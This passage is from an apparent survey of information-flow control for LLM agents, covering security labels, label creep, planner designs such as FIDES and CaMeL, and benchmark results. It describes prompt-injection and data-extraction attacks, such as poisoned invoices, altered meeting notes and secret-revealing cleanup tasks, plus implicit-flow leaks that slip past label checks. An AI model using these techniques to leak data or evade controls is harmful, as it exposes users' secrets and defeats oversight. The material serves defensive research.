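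Tools must also keep the labels on any data they store. Zhong and colleagues give the example of one tool that is allowed to send private messages and another that returns sent messages with a public label. An agent can email a secret to its own user and then read it back as public data. They call this laundering. To prevent it, the mail system has to keep the label with the message.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tests a label check on every tool call that writes or shares data. The system, FlowSeal, runs the check outside the model because a model may not notice that it is disclosing anything, as the paper's attacks show. In one attack, an outsider shares a page that mixes true and invented records about someone and asks the agent to clean it up. The entries that the agent refuses to delete reveal which records are real. Another attack leaves a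 blank section in a shared document for the agent to complete.

Shim and colleagues first tried their three new attacks on a model with a detailed prompt telling it to verify identities and obtain consent. The attacks extracted between 43.8 and 75.6 per cent of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9 to 3.0 per cent for older attacks on the same defence. With FlowSeal, leakage across all their tests was between 0 and 3.3 per cent. Agents completed 72.4 per cent of the harmless tasks with FlowSeal and 75.9 per cent with the best of the other defences.

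These results support moving the check out of the conversation, but they don't cover every attacker. Shim and colleagues exclude prompt injection from their threat model. FlowSeal also uses a language model to check whether a proposed output reveals a protected record. That model receives only the records and the output, so an attacker can't use the conversation to persuade it, but it can still misjudge a paraphrase.

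### Treating the context as a sink

In the worked run, the model's uncertainty about the target fell from 3 bits to 0 at step 2, before the program checked any output. Checks at outgoing tools limit who can receive the secret, but not what the model learns.

To do that, the program must treat the context as a sink with its own clearance c, and admit an item with label ℓ only if ℓ ⊑ c. If the employee's conversation has the clearance "all staff", the program rejects the memo and the model still has 3 bits of uncertainty. The reply to this employee needs no further label check, because it can draw only on the model's weights and data that all staff may read. If the finance director asks the same question, the program can open a separate context with a higher clearance and admit the memo there.

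Bhatt and colleagues' rule for email assistants is one example of this, and it bases the clearance on everyone who will take part in the exchange. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) applies the same idea to integrity by admitting only trusted information to the stage where the model plans its actions, so instructions in an untrusted email can't reach the planner.

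If the model runs on another company's servers, the context is also literally a sink, because the agent sends all of it there at every step. The coding assistant in TechRadar's account disclosed production passwords this way before it wrote anything about them. A clearance on the assistant's context could have prevented this, but a label check on its emails would not have.

A strict clearance makes some tasks impossible. If the memo isn't allowed in the assistant's context, the assistant can't forward it to the finance director unless the program stores the memo in a variable that the planner can pass on without reading.

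### Why labels miss aggregation

Labels have the same gap as AgentCrypt's default rule. If Cem may read both the calendar and the consultant's invoice, he is in the intersection of their reader sets, so he may also read the conclusion that the target is Firm 5.

Using different labels wouldn't help, because the definition of the join produces the same result in every lattice:

if ℓ₁ ⊑ c and ℓ₂ ⊑ c, then ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂ ⊑ c

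A reader cleared for every source is also cleared for any result derived from them. Treating the context as a sink does not change this, because a context allowed to hold each of two records separately is also allowed to hold them together.

An administrator can add a rule that raises the label above the join, such as one that lets only the deal team see anything derived from both the director's calendar and a consultant's invoice. The assistant would then refuse to give Cem the conclusion. But as with a Chinese Wall, the administrator has to know in advance which combination is dangerous, and Cem could still read the two records and work out the answer himself.

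### Label creep

Joining labels can only keep the context's label the same or make it more restrictive. Since an agent's context keeps most of what it has read, one restricted item restricts all later output. This is called label creep. After the assistant has found the memo, it can't tell the employee when the canteen opens, because that reply would also carry the memo's label. If the agent reads the memo for Ana and Ben and then a personnel file for Cem and Dana, the intersection of the two reader sets is empty, and nobody may read anything it writes afterwards.

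Labels are easier to track through an ordinary program than through a language model, because the program's source code shows which variables each calculation uses. In a language model, every earlier word can influence the next one, and the output doesn't show which ones did. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes label propagation through language models as an open problem, and says that for now we can only assume an output carries the labels of all its inputs. Costa and colleagues call this assumption sound but possibly too conservative.

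Labelling smaller units of data reduces label creep a little. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that a web agent could label text by the site it came from. A program can then discard a restricted paragraph and keep the rest of a search result, but the labels on the remaining text still join when the model reads it. Reducing label creep further requires a way to decide which inputs an output needs.

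#### Rerunning the model with fewer documents

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, look for a smaller context that supports the same answer. The model first writes an answer y using the full context C. The program then considers a more permissive label L′, removes every document whose label may not flow to L′, and measures how much less likely the model now finds y. It accepts L′ if

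U(y, C) − U(y, C restricted to L′) ≤ λ

Here U is negative perplexity, where perplexity measures how poorly the model predicts a text, and λ is the tolerance. If the smaller context passes, the model writes a new answer from it, and the program returns only that answer, with the label L′.

The second run protects the secret because the model writes the returned text without the removed documents. Neither an injected instruction nor a misjudgement of the documents' influence can put their contents into that text. A misjudgement can still make the answer worse if the program removes a document the model needed.

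However, the choice of L′ depends on all the documents, including the restricted ones. If the assistant answers the employee when the memo was irrelevant and refuses when it mattered, she learns something from whether she gets an answer. With n possible labels, this choice can reveal up to log₂ n bits per question, or one bit if there are two labels. She could learn more over several carefully chosen questions. Siddiqui and colleagues' safety argument covers the text of the answer but not this signal.

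In a test on synthetic questions about personal records, each question came with 14 documents, which allow 16,384 combinations of labels, and some questions had several correct minimal combinations. The method found exactly the right set for 86 per cent of the questions with both the 7- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. Asking the models which documents they had used gave the right answer for only 2 and 13 per cent respectively. The sources a model reports are therefore a poor basis for a label, at least with these older models.

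The method did worse on longer news articles. In 647 of 3,465 questions, the answer needed only the trusted article, so the label could be relaxed. Even when the search always supplied the relevant articles, the method relaxed the label in only 57 per cent of these cases with the smaller model and 39 per cent with the larger. For every 100 successful relaxations, it also dropped about 23 labels it should have kept with the smaller model and 19 with the larger. The second run would keep those errors from revealing the restricted article, but the new answer would lack information it needed.

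Siddiqui and colleagues also report a more permissive label than the baseline in over 85 per cent of cases in an agent test. The test used 40 handwritten conversations, and the label could be relaxed in only 20 of them. Most of the experiments used the correct answer from the dataset in place of the model's first answer, which makes the task easier than it would be in a working agent.

#### Masking what the next step doesn't need

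RTBAS, the system by Zhong and colleagues, chooses which parts of the history the model sees before it writes. A screener marks the parts that seem relevant to the next step, and the program joins their labels. The program then masks every part whose label may not flow to the joined label. If the joined label breaks a tool's policy, the program asks the user for permission before running the call.

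If the employee asks about the canteen after the assistant has read the memo, the screener should mark only the canteen page as relevant. The program then masks the memo, and the reply can carry the label "all staff". If the screener wrongly marks the memo too, the user gets an unnecessary question. If it overlooks something the task needs, the answer is worse. Zhong and colleagues argue that neither mistake compromises security, since the model never reads anything above the label that its output receives. As in Siddiqui and colleagues' method, though, the screener has read the restricted text, and its selection may depend on that text.

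Another weakness of RTBAS is that it treats unlabelled text as public and trusted. If the mail search doesn't label the memo, the system will treat the target's name as public. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend giving unlabelled documents the most restrictive label instead, which is safer but makes label creep worse.

Zhong and colleagues tested RTBAS with two screeners, a language model that judges relevance and a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks with planted prompt injections, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policy. Under attack, it lost less than 1 per cent of task performance with the language-model screener and 3 per cent with the attention screener. Without attacks, it lost 10 per cent with the language-model screener and 7.4 per cent with the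 attention screener.

Completion rates varied widely between kinds of work. The agent completed only 22 per cent of tasks on the messaging service Slack with the language-model screener and 33 per cent with the attention screener. These tasks often required acting on untrusted web pages. The tests skipped suspicious calls instead of asking a user to approve them, so some of these tasks might have succeeded with approval. The perfect security score depends on the labels. In one test, RTBAS did not track a possible injection in text that the user had written, which was labelled as trusted.

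For privacy, Zhong and colleagues wrote 37 tasks involving payments, flights and shopping. They compared RTBAS with a system that asks the user before every tool call:

| Method | Tasks with unnecessary questions | Tasks where it masked data when it should have asked |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before every call | 11 of 37 | 0 of 37 |
| Mask all private data | 0 of 37 | 19 of 37 |
| RTBAS, language-model screener | 3 of 37 | 4 of 37 |
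| RTBAS, attention screener | 6 of 37 | 4 of 37 |

(The paper's definitions of the two error rates are swapped relative to its analysis, and the table follows the analysis.) Asking fewer unnecessary questions also matters for security, because people who have to approve every call may stop reading the requests.

The attention screener was less precise than these counts suggest. It identified exactly the right categories of private data for 57.3 per cent of the tool calls, hardly better than the 56.7 per cent achieved by assuming that every call used everything. The language-model screener did so for 70 per cent. Both screeners roughly doubled the time and tokens needed for a banking task.

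#### Measuring influence in bits

*GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a passage influenced the output, rather than only whether it did. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The method, Geometric Information Flow (GIF), estimates how much the model's next token Y would reveal about a small amount of random noise U, with variance τ, if that noise were added to the embeddings of one passage. This amount is written I(U; Y).

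Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large model, so GIF uses a simpler approximation:

GIF = ½ [log₂(1 + τλ₁) + log₂(1 + τλ₂) + …]

Each λ measures how strongly the model's output probabilities respond to noise in one direction. A direction with no effect contributes nothing, and one with τλ = 3 contributes one bit. In Štorek and colleagues' example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend him at a salary of $200,000. The method attributes 82 bits of influence on the recommendation to that instruction, 27 to the employer's hiring criteria, and 16 to the rest of the context. A program can use such scores to ignore passages with little influence and examine the others.

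Štorek and colleagues prove that

I(U; Y) ≤ GIF + o(τ) as τ → 0

The last term is an error that shrinks faster than τ. The proof was checked with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. The proof assumes that the model responds smoothly to small changes around the current prompt.

The theorem covers only slight changes to an embedding. Replacing "Firm 5" with "Firm 3" in the memo is a jump from one embedding to another, so the proof doesn't limit how much the output reveals about which firm the memo named. The reply might barely change when noise is added to the embedding of "Firm 5" and still have been different if the memo had named Firm 3. For the same reason, the 82 bits in the hiring example, which depend on the size of the noise, can't be compared with the 3 bits that identify the takeover target. An administrator also still has to choose a score below which the system ignores a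 passage's influence.

The practical version weakens the guarantee further because it estimates the scores by random sampling, so the bound holds only with a chosen probability. Štorek and colleagues also show that scores from a small model can predict influence in a model up to 200 times larger. Such predictions help when the larger model's internals are unavailable, but the proof applies only to the model that produced the scores.

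Štorek and colleagues tested GIF as a detector on three agent benchmarks with six open-weight models, and report near-perfect recall, meaning that it missed almost none of the harmful flows. Recall doesn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged every passage would have perfect recall. They therefore gave the flagged passages to a small language model for a final decision. This combination matched or exceeded GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting on a score that does count false alarms, and cost about an eightieth as much.

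The small model's decision can then release an output that the ordinary join would have blocked. GIF leaves the restricted text in the context while the agent's model writes, so if the small model is wrong, the output may contain the secret itself.

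## Planners that act on data they cannot see

An agent can forward a memo without reading it. The program around the model can store the text in a variable and give the model only the variable's name. The model then chooses the next step without the memo in its context, so the memo's label doesn't restrict everything the agent does afterwards. This is the most developed remedy for label creep, and it also limits what the planning model can learn.

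### One model plans and another reads

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an agent into two models to resist prompt injection. One, the planner, receives the user's request and can call tools, but it refers to untrusted material only by name. The other, a quarantined model, reads the material but has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email can only make it give a bad answer.

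Costa and colleagues trace how several planners handle a task such as summarising a user's three latest emails and sending the summary to a colleague. The emails are untrusted, since anyone can send one, and only their senders and recipients may read them.

| After this step | Context label, basic planner | Context label, variable-passing planner |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | Trusted, public | Trusted, public |
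| The agent fetches the emails | Untrusted, readers of all three emails | Trusted, public |
| A model writes the summary | Untrusted, readers of all three emails | Trusted, public |
| The planner proposes to send it | Untrusted, so the program refuses | Trusted, so the program allows the call |

In the basic planner, the emails enter the context at the second step. An injected instruction could have caused any tool call after that, so a rule that only trusted decisions may send messages blocks the last step. The variable-passing planner receives only the name of a variable that holds the emails. It has the quarantined model summarise them, and the program stores the summary in a second variable. The planner then calls the messaging tool with the colleague's name and the name of the second variable, and the program inserts the summary just before the tool runs. If the planner opened the first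 variable and wrote the summary itself, its context would become untrusted and the program would refuse the call, as with the basic planner.

The summary is still untrusted. One of the emails could contain instructions that make the quarantined model write an empty or false summary, and the planner would send it. But the email can't change the recipient or add another tool call.

The split also means that the two models can learn different things. If the memo naming the takeover target is stored in a variable, the planner still has 3 bits of uncertainty about the target, while a quarantined model that summarises the memo has none. If the quarantined model runs on another company's servers, the name has left the company even though the planner never received it.

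### Tasks whose steps depend on the data

A planner that can't read its data can still complete a task if some sequence of steps works whatever the data contain. Costa and colleagues call such a task data-independent. Let D be the set of possible contents of the data store, and S(d) the set of action sequences that solve the task when the store contains d. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence belongs to S(d) for every d in D.

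Forwarding three emails meets this condition, and so does summarising them if a quarantined model writes the summary. Checking them for a meeting request and adding any meeting to the calendar does not, because the agent should create an event in some cases and do nothing in others. The planner needs one bit of information from the emails, and Costa and colleagues show how it can get that bit without reading them:

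1. The planner fetches the emails into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, and the program allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer.
3. The program shows the planner the answer.
4. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into another variable.
5. The planner calls the calendar tool with that variable, without reading the details.

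An attacker can still send a meeting request and put an event with any details on the calendar. A to-do list is harder to handle because each item may require a different tool, and the planner needs a good deal of information about an item before it can choose the tool.

### How FIDES hides and reveals data

FIDES, the planner that Costa and colleagues built, hides only the data that would make the context's label more restrictive. When a tool returns a result, the program compares each part's label with the context's label, replaces the parts that must be hidden with variables, and shows the planner the rest. For example, the planner might see an email's timestamp but only a variable name in place of its body.

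In the acquisition example, suppose an employee's conversation is labeled "trusted, all staff". She asks about next quarter's large payments, and the search returns a payment calendar and the memo. FIDES would show the planner the calendar and put the memo in a variable. The planner can pass the variable to a tool, query the quarantined model about it, or inspect it. Inspecting it adds the memo's text to the context, which then takes on the memo's label.

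When the planner passes a variable to a tool, the variable's contents keep their own label, so the program can set different requirements for different parts of the call. For an email, it can require that the decision to send and the recipient's address come from trusted data, while allowing an untrusted message.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. Under the trusted-action policy, a tool with real consequences runs only if the decision to call it, and any argument that matters, came from trusted data. Under the authorised-readers policy, a tool may send data with reader set S to recipients R only if

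R ⊆ S

so everyone who receives the data must already be entitled to read it.

A system can require both policies or accept either one. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, which uses the policies from FIDES's tests, lets a tool send data if either is satisfied. A user can then deliberately send restricted data to someone outside the reader set, as long as no untrusted text influenced the decision. That suits a manager who wants to share her own figures, but it would also let a careless employee send the memo to a supplier. By default, Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless and check only tool calls, although they note that the check can cover replies. In this default form, FIDES limits what outsiders can learn through an injected instruction, but it doesn't stop the employee from asking the assistant to show her the memo.

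#### Ranking answers by how much they can carry

A yes or no carries at most 1 bit and a choice from a longer list more, while free text has no fixed limit. FIDES adds the type of an answer to its label and ranks the types by capacity:

yes/no ⊑ choice from a list ⊑ free text

A policy can then let a yes or no drawn from an untrusted email influence what the agent does next, while blocking sentences from the same email from doing so. Willison describes a similar design for finding this month's invoices, in which a separate model reads each file and reports only whether it is relevant. A malicious file may cause that model to report it as relevant, but it can't pass instructions to the coordinating agent.

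The type limits how much each answer can reveal, but not how much the answers can reveal together. Joining two yes/no labels gives another yes/no label, so the context's label doesn't show how many answers the planner has read. If a policy released yes/no answers about the memo, the planner could ask whether the target is among the first four firms, then halve the remaining group twice. Those three answers would identify the target, even though each has the lowest-ranked type. To limit what the planner or the employee can learn, the system would also have to count the answers, much as systems that use differential privacy track a privacy budget.

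### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, which cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. They combined these with 36 attacker goals, planted as instructions in the data the tools returned. The attacker knew which tools the agent had. The table gives the results with GPT-4o. Completion rates are for runs without attacks, and the last column is the plain average of the four environments.

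| Planner | Successful injections | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| Variables only, with checks | 0 | 48.0% | 44.0% | 56.3% | 35.2% | 45.9% |
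| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

(The injection counts leave out cases that AgentDojo had misjudged, such as calls that the program had blocked.)

The tests also included a defence based on tool permissions, which asked the model, before it started, to discard every tool the task didn't need. This cut successful injections from 152 to 20. The remaining 20 presumably needed only tools that the user's task also needed.

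With policy checks, no injections succeeded against any planner. Without them, 21 succeeded against FIDES because nothing stopped the planner from opening an untrusted variable and continuing. The checks therefore provided the security, while hiding data let the agent complete more tasks with the checks in place. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with the same checks. With o1, a reasoning model, Costa and colleagues report an advantage of 16 per cent. Better reasoning helped because the model had to use variables correctly. On the travel tasks, FIDES completed 68 per cent with o1 and 41 per cent with GPT-4o.

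The basic planner did better on travel with GPT-4o because many travel tools could run safely in an untrusted context, so hiding data only made the work harder. By contrast, over 40 per cent of the banking and Slack tasks were data-dependent, compared with 5 per cent of the office tasks. Many banking tasks required the agent to follow the instructions in a file. Reading the file made the context untrusted, which blocked the payment.

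One banking task succeeded by luck. The agent was supposed to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction's subject was hidden from the planner in a variable, but the planner could see the amounts, treated a large one as suspicious, and changed the password. This broke no rule because the amounts were trusted.

The zeros are weaker evidence than they seem. AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. A company does not know in advance which fields attackers will use. The tests also left out two parts of the design that matter for secrecy. Variables hid untrusted data but not confidential data, and the quarantined model's answers had no restricted types, because few of the tasks needed them.

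These results also come from models that OpenAI has since replaced. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) left AgentDojo out of its tests partly because current frontier models resist the benchmark's injections without any defence. AgentDojo can still show how much of an agent's work a defence prevents, but it is now a weak test of whether the defence stops attacks.

### CaMeL: a plan written as code

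Hiding data from the planner protects its choice of steps but not the values used in them. In Willison's account of CaMeL, a user makes the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". If an attacker has altered the meeting notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The planner would then send the document to the attacker while following exactly the steps the user wanted.

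CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), tracks those values. Willison, who says it addresses a flaw in his own pattern, and the background section of *SPA* describe how it works:

1. A planning model turns the user's request into code in a Python-like language.
2. An interpreter, a program that executes the code, carries out each step and calls the tools.
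3. When a step requires understanding untrusted text, a quarantined model without tools extracts the value.
4. The system attaches capabilities to each value, which record where it came from and who may receive it.
5. Before a tool runs, the system checks the capabilities of its inputs against that tool's policy.

For Bob's document, a policy could require the address to come from the user's contacts and not from the meeting notes. It could also require that Bob is allowed to read the document. (Unlike Hardy's tokens of the same name, these capabilities are closer to labels.)

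The planning model never receives the values that the code produces, so an injected instruction can't rewrite the plan. FIDES is more flexible because its planner may inspect a variable, subject to the restrictions that follow. CaMeL's policies can express finer conditions than a comparison of two labels, but *SPA* points out that CaMeL's security then depends on each tool's policy being correct and complete.

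*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* reports that deterministic defences such as FIDES and CaMeL reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30 per cent. However, it argues that such comparisons are unfair because they count only what the defended agent completes without human help, while the undefended agent may take any action. In practice, many agents ask the user before doing anything consequential, so an undefended agent interrupts its user often.

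### Counting the approvals

A fairer comparison would give every agent access to the same human help and count how often it needs it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* does this with two measures. The first is the total number of human approvals in the tasks an agent completes. The second, TCR@k, is the share of all tasks it completes with at most k approvals each, so TCR@0 is the share it completes with no approvals.

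The paper also introduces Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the labels and policies. Before opening a variable, the planner must explain why it needs to and list the calls it will make next. It can also ask the user to endorse the contents, which marks them as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs that each need a consequential tool call, one endorsement replaces ten approvals.

The table shows results on AgentDojo's 97 tasks, averaged over five runs. The basic agent asks for approval before every consequential call, while the basic agent with labels asks only when a call fails a policy check.

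| Model | Agent | Completed with any number of approvals | Total approvals | Completed with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 59.4 | 28.0% |
| | Basic with labels | 72.2% | 39.4 | 38.4% |
| | FIDES | 56.3% | 7.8 | 50.3% |
| | Prudentia | 61.4% | 23.8 | 42.5% |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 52.0 | 35.1% |
| | Basic with labels | 72.3% | 40.4 | 43.4% |
| | FIDES | 78.9% | 41.3 | 57.1% |
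| | Prudentia | 80.0% | 7.3 | 72.7% |

Labels alone removed the need for approval from between 22 per cent (GPT-5) and 34 per cent (GPT-4o) of the basic agent's consequential calls. The agent made the same calls with and without labels. Planning around the policies reduced approvals much more, but only with a capable model. With GPT-5, Prudentia needed 7.3 approvals and FIDES needed 41.3. With GPT-4o, Prudentia needed three times as many approvals as FIDES and completed fewer tasks without human help. FIDES's count with GPT-4o is low partly because it failed more tasks, which the total excludes.

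No people took part in these tests. The paper assumes that a user would approve every call in a successful task and reject any call caused by an injection. Real users may approve requests without reading them. Mistakenly endorsing an email does more damage than mistakenly approving a call, because endorsement makes the agent treat everything in the email as trusted. The paper leaves the design of the approval screens to future work.

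Prudentia doesn't offer declassification in the same way. Whether a private document may go to someone depends on who that person is, so the user has to approve the particular call.

On WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, injections diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 per cent of tests, depending on the model and website. None diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the planner never had to read untrusted text. Prudentia's extra planning also makes it more expensive. With GPT-4o, an AgentDojo task cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 US cents with Prudentia, depending on the environment, and 0.4 to 1.1 cents with the basic planner and labels.

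### Memory across requests

Hidden data can cause harm later if the agent remembers it. In an example from *SPA*, a user asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep its details, but an attacker has put his own account number on it. On Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. The attack needs no hidden instruction because the user requests the payment.

*SPA*'s planner writes one complete plan for each request before any tool runs. The plan can use only six kinds of step, including tool calls, conditions and loops, so a program can follow the labels through every branch in advance. If the program rejects the plan, the request fails and the planner can't try again. *SPA* stores tool results in memory with their labels. Later planners receive only a description of each result, which an earlier planner wrote before the tool returned anything.

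On Tuesday, the planner would find a description of an invoice and write a plan to pay it. The program would restore the "untrusted" label. If the payment tool required trusted inputs, the program would then reject the plan, even if the invoice was genuine.

This strictness reduced task completion in tests with GPT-5.4-nano, a small model. Label checks lowered completion from 53.0 to 29.0 per cent on AgentDojo, and from 62.5 to 35.3 per cent on a version that split each task into two to five requests. Hiding stored values from the planner had a much smaller effect. Without label checks, showing the values raised completion only from 62.5 to 65.9 per cent. With label checks on, the agent reused an earlier result in 89.9 per cent of the cases where that result was available.

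The tests give little evidence of how much protection the label checks add. Fixing the plan in advance had already cut the attack success rate to 0.4 per cent on AgentDojo and 0.3 per cent on the longer version. Label checks lowered these rates to zero and 0.2 per cent, and two of the remaining attacks counted as successes came from runs in which the program had rejected the plan. *SPA* acknowledges that its tests hardly cover delayed attacks through memory, which are the main reason for the design.

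### Tools without labels and refused calls

Most existing tools return data without labels. APPA, the system by Kravchenko and colleagues, marks such data as unknown and lets the agent continue until a check needs the missing label. A procedure approved in advance may then assign one, within a fixed limit on how permissive the label can be. If no procedure applies, the check fails. This is safer than treating unlabelled text as public and trusted, as RTBAS does, and it doesn't stop the agent as early as treating all such text as secret would.

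APPA also checks the label the context would have after a call, which matters for tools that read and send data in one step. One tool in the tests reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone. Before the call, the context contains nothing secret, so checking only its current label would allow the email.

When APPA refuses a call, it shows the agent which approved steps could make the call acceptable. The agent may need to complete an earlier step, get permission for that one call, or pass the data through an approved filter that removes the sensitive parts. If the call was refused because of the context's label, reading more data can't help, because labels only become more restrictive.

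Another option is to read the data in a child branch, a temporary copy of the conversation. Suppose a support agent has to read a public bug report and then update an internal database. The child reads the report and may return only a ticket number, a severity level and a component name. The program then discards the child's conversation, and the main agent never receives the report's text. A malicious report could still make the child return the wrong severity, so Kravchenko and colleagues let whoever runs the system decide whether the main agent may treat these values as trusted.

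No attack succeeded in 1,320 runs of APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash on two benchmarks. The agents completed 64 to 77 per cent of tasks on AgentThreatBench, an existing benchmark, and 87 to 91 per cent on Bench-Corp, a set of 20 office scenarios that tests recovery from refusals. The runs repeat only 44 task designs, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,320 different tasks would be.

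On Bench-Corp, the Luna agent completed 88 per cent of tasks with the full system, 56.5 per cent without child branches and 35 per cent without the suggested remedies. No attack succeeded in any of these versions, so the security came from the checks, while the two recovery features accounted for much of the completed work.

The comparison with FIDES is less convincing. Two versions of FIDES completed 36 to 46 per cent of Bench-Corp tasks and allowed 26 to 35 per cent of attacks. But Kravchenko and colleagues set up those versions themselves, with policies that lacked several of the rules the benchmark tests, such as exactly who may receive a file. The corresponding author also has an address at Archestra, a vendor.

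### What people can use

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the first steps towards using these designs in products. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has experimental support that users must switch on. It keeps one label for the whole context and enforces policies only for selected GitHub tools so far. GitHub's server for agents can label its results, but only on request. Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes a security module with variables and a quarantined model.

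Microsoft describes these as prototypes and invites developers to experiment with them. It gives no figures on how many people use them or how many attacks they stop. It has also released a gateway that adds labels to tools without their own. For each tool, someone has to define the structure of its results, write a function that calculates their labels, and write or choose a policy.

### Who assigns the labels

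All these systems rely on labels and policies that someone has supplied. Costa and colleagues assume that labels come with the data or that a program can infer them. In *SPA* and APPA, whoever deploys the agent must describe what each tool returns and what it may receive. GitHub's server labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted.

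A label that is too strict makes the agent refuse harmless work or ask for needless approvals, so somebody will probably notice, complain and have the label corrected. For example, Costa and colleagues infer an email's permitted readers from its sender and recipients, which is too strict if the sender has shared the email more widely.

A label that is too permissive causes no refusal, so people may not notice it. Suppose someone on the deal team types the target's name into a calendar invitation that all staff can read. The program labels the invitation "all staff", every check passes, and the employee can learn all 3 bits. The system would have kept the name's original label if the agent had copied the name, but it can't track a copy that a person types.

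Wrong integrity labels can let an attacker control the planner. If an employee pastes a customer's bug report into a private repository, GitHub's rule marks the text as trusted. An instruction hidden in the report can then enter the planner's context, and the trusted-action policy will allow the resulting calls. Costa and colleagues mention that a system might mark a document as trusted after it passes a prompt-injection detector, but they warn that this can weaken the guarantee because the detector will sometimes be wrong.

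Microsoft suggests inferring some policies from the descriptions that tools already provide, such as whether a tool only reads data. This would save a lot of work, but a malicious tool's description could be false. *SPA* can hide the installed tools' descriptions from its planner. The planner then uses imagined tools, which another step matches to real ones. The matching failed in about three-quarters of runs, and with label checks the agent completed only 6.7 per cent of AgentDojo tasks. The system still needs correct policies even with the descriptions hidden, and *SPA* leaves measuring the effect of wrong ones to future work.

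## What the security proofs cover and what still leaks

Even when its labels are correct, a FIDES or CaMeL agent can still reveal a secret through its choice of actions, because a tool call may depend on restricted data without containing any of it. Whether a security proof covers such leaks depends on how it defines secrecy, and the definitions in the published proofs for agents differ greatly in strength.

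### Two definitions of secrecy

Goguen and Meseguer introduced noninterference in 1982. It requires that changing the secret inputs changes nothing an unauthorised observer can see. Write d₁ ≈ d₂ when two data stores contain the same public data, whatever secrets they hold. A program P that always does the same thing with the same data satisfies noninterference if

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies P(d₁) ≈ P(d₂)

An observer who already knows the public data then gains zero bits about the secrets.

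Explicit secrecy is weaker. Each run of a program follows one path, meaning a particular sequence of steps. Let g be the function that describes what those steps do to a data store. If the run that starts from d₁ has the effect g, explicit secrecy requires that for every d₂,

d₁ ≈ d₂ implies g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

This applies the same steps to both stores, even if the program would have taken different steps on d₂. It therefore detects secret data that the steps copy into public data, but not what an observer can infer from the choice of steps.

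A one-line program separates the two definitions:

```
if target = Firm 5 then page := 1 else page := 0
```

Suppose a program writes 1 to a public page if the secret target is Firm 5, and 0 otherwise. Explicit secrecy holds because the write step on each path would write the same value whatever the target was. Noninterference fails because the page shows whether the target is Firm 5. If eight firms are equally likely, a reader gains 3 bits from a 1 and about 0.19 bits from a 0, or about 0.54 bits on average. A program that copied the target's name to the page would fail both tests.

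Costa and colleagues prove explicit secrecy for the label-tracking loop beneath FIDES, but acknowledge that anyone who sees the order of the tool calls may still infer something from it. Noninterference is a stronger guarantee, but in their view it would in effect forbid an agent to use any tool that writes public data after any tool that may have read a secret. For example, an assistant that had searched the finance director's mail could not then book him a restaurant. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system that tracks private data on phones, involve the same compromise.

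FIDES labels both the decision to call a tool and the data in the call, but its authorised-readers policy checks only the data. Suppose the planner reads the memo naming the target and decides from it whether to send a supplier a public web page stored in a variable. The page keeps its public label, so the policy allows the call. The supplier can then learn something about the memo from whether the page arrives.

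### What a skipped step reveals

A system can catch the one-line program by giving whatever happens inside a branch the label of the branch's condition. *SPA* does this, and so does CaMeL in its strict mode. But that isn't enough for a program that Fenton described in 1974 and Denning made well known:

```
b := true
c := true
if secret then b := false
if b then c := false
publish c
```

Suppose a system raises a variable's label whenever the program assigns to it inside a branch with a secret condition.

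| | If the secret is true | If the secret is false |
|---|---|---|
| Third line | b becomes false and gets a secret label | Skipped, so b stays true and public |
| Fourth line | Skipped, so c stays true and public | c becomes false and stays public |
| Published value | true | false |

In both cases c has the same value as the secret but a public label. The system did not raise c's label because it can only label assignments that run.

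Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that CaMeL's tracking blocks a message sent directly from a branch with a secret condition, but misses one that depends on a variable the program would have changed had it taken the other branch. Strict mode addresses the first case, but it can't help with the second as long as it labels only the steps the program carries out.

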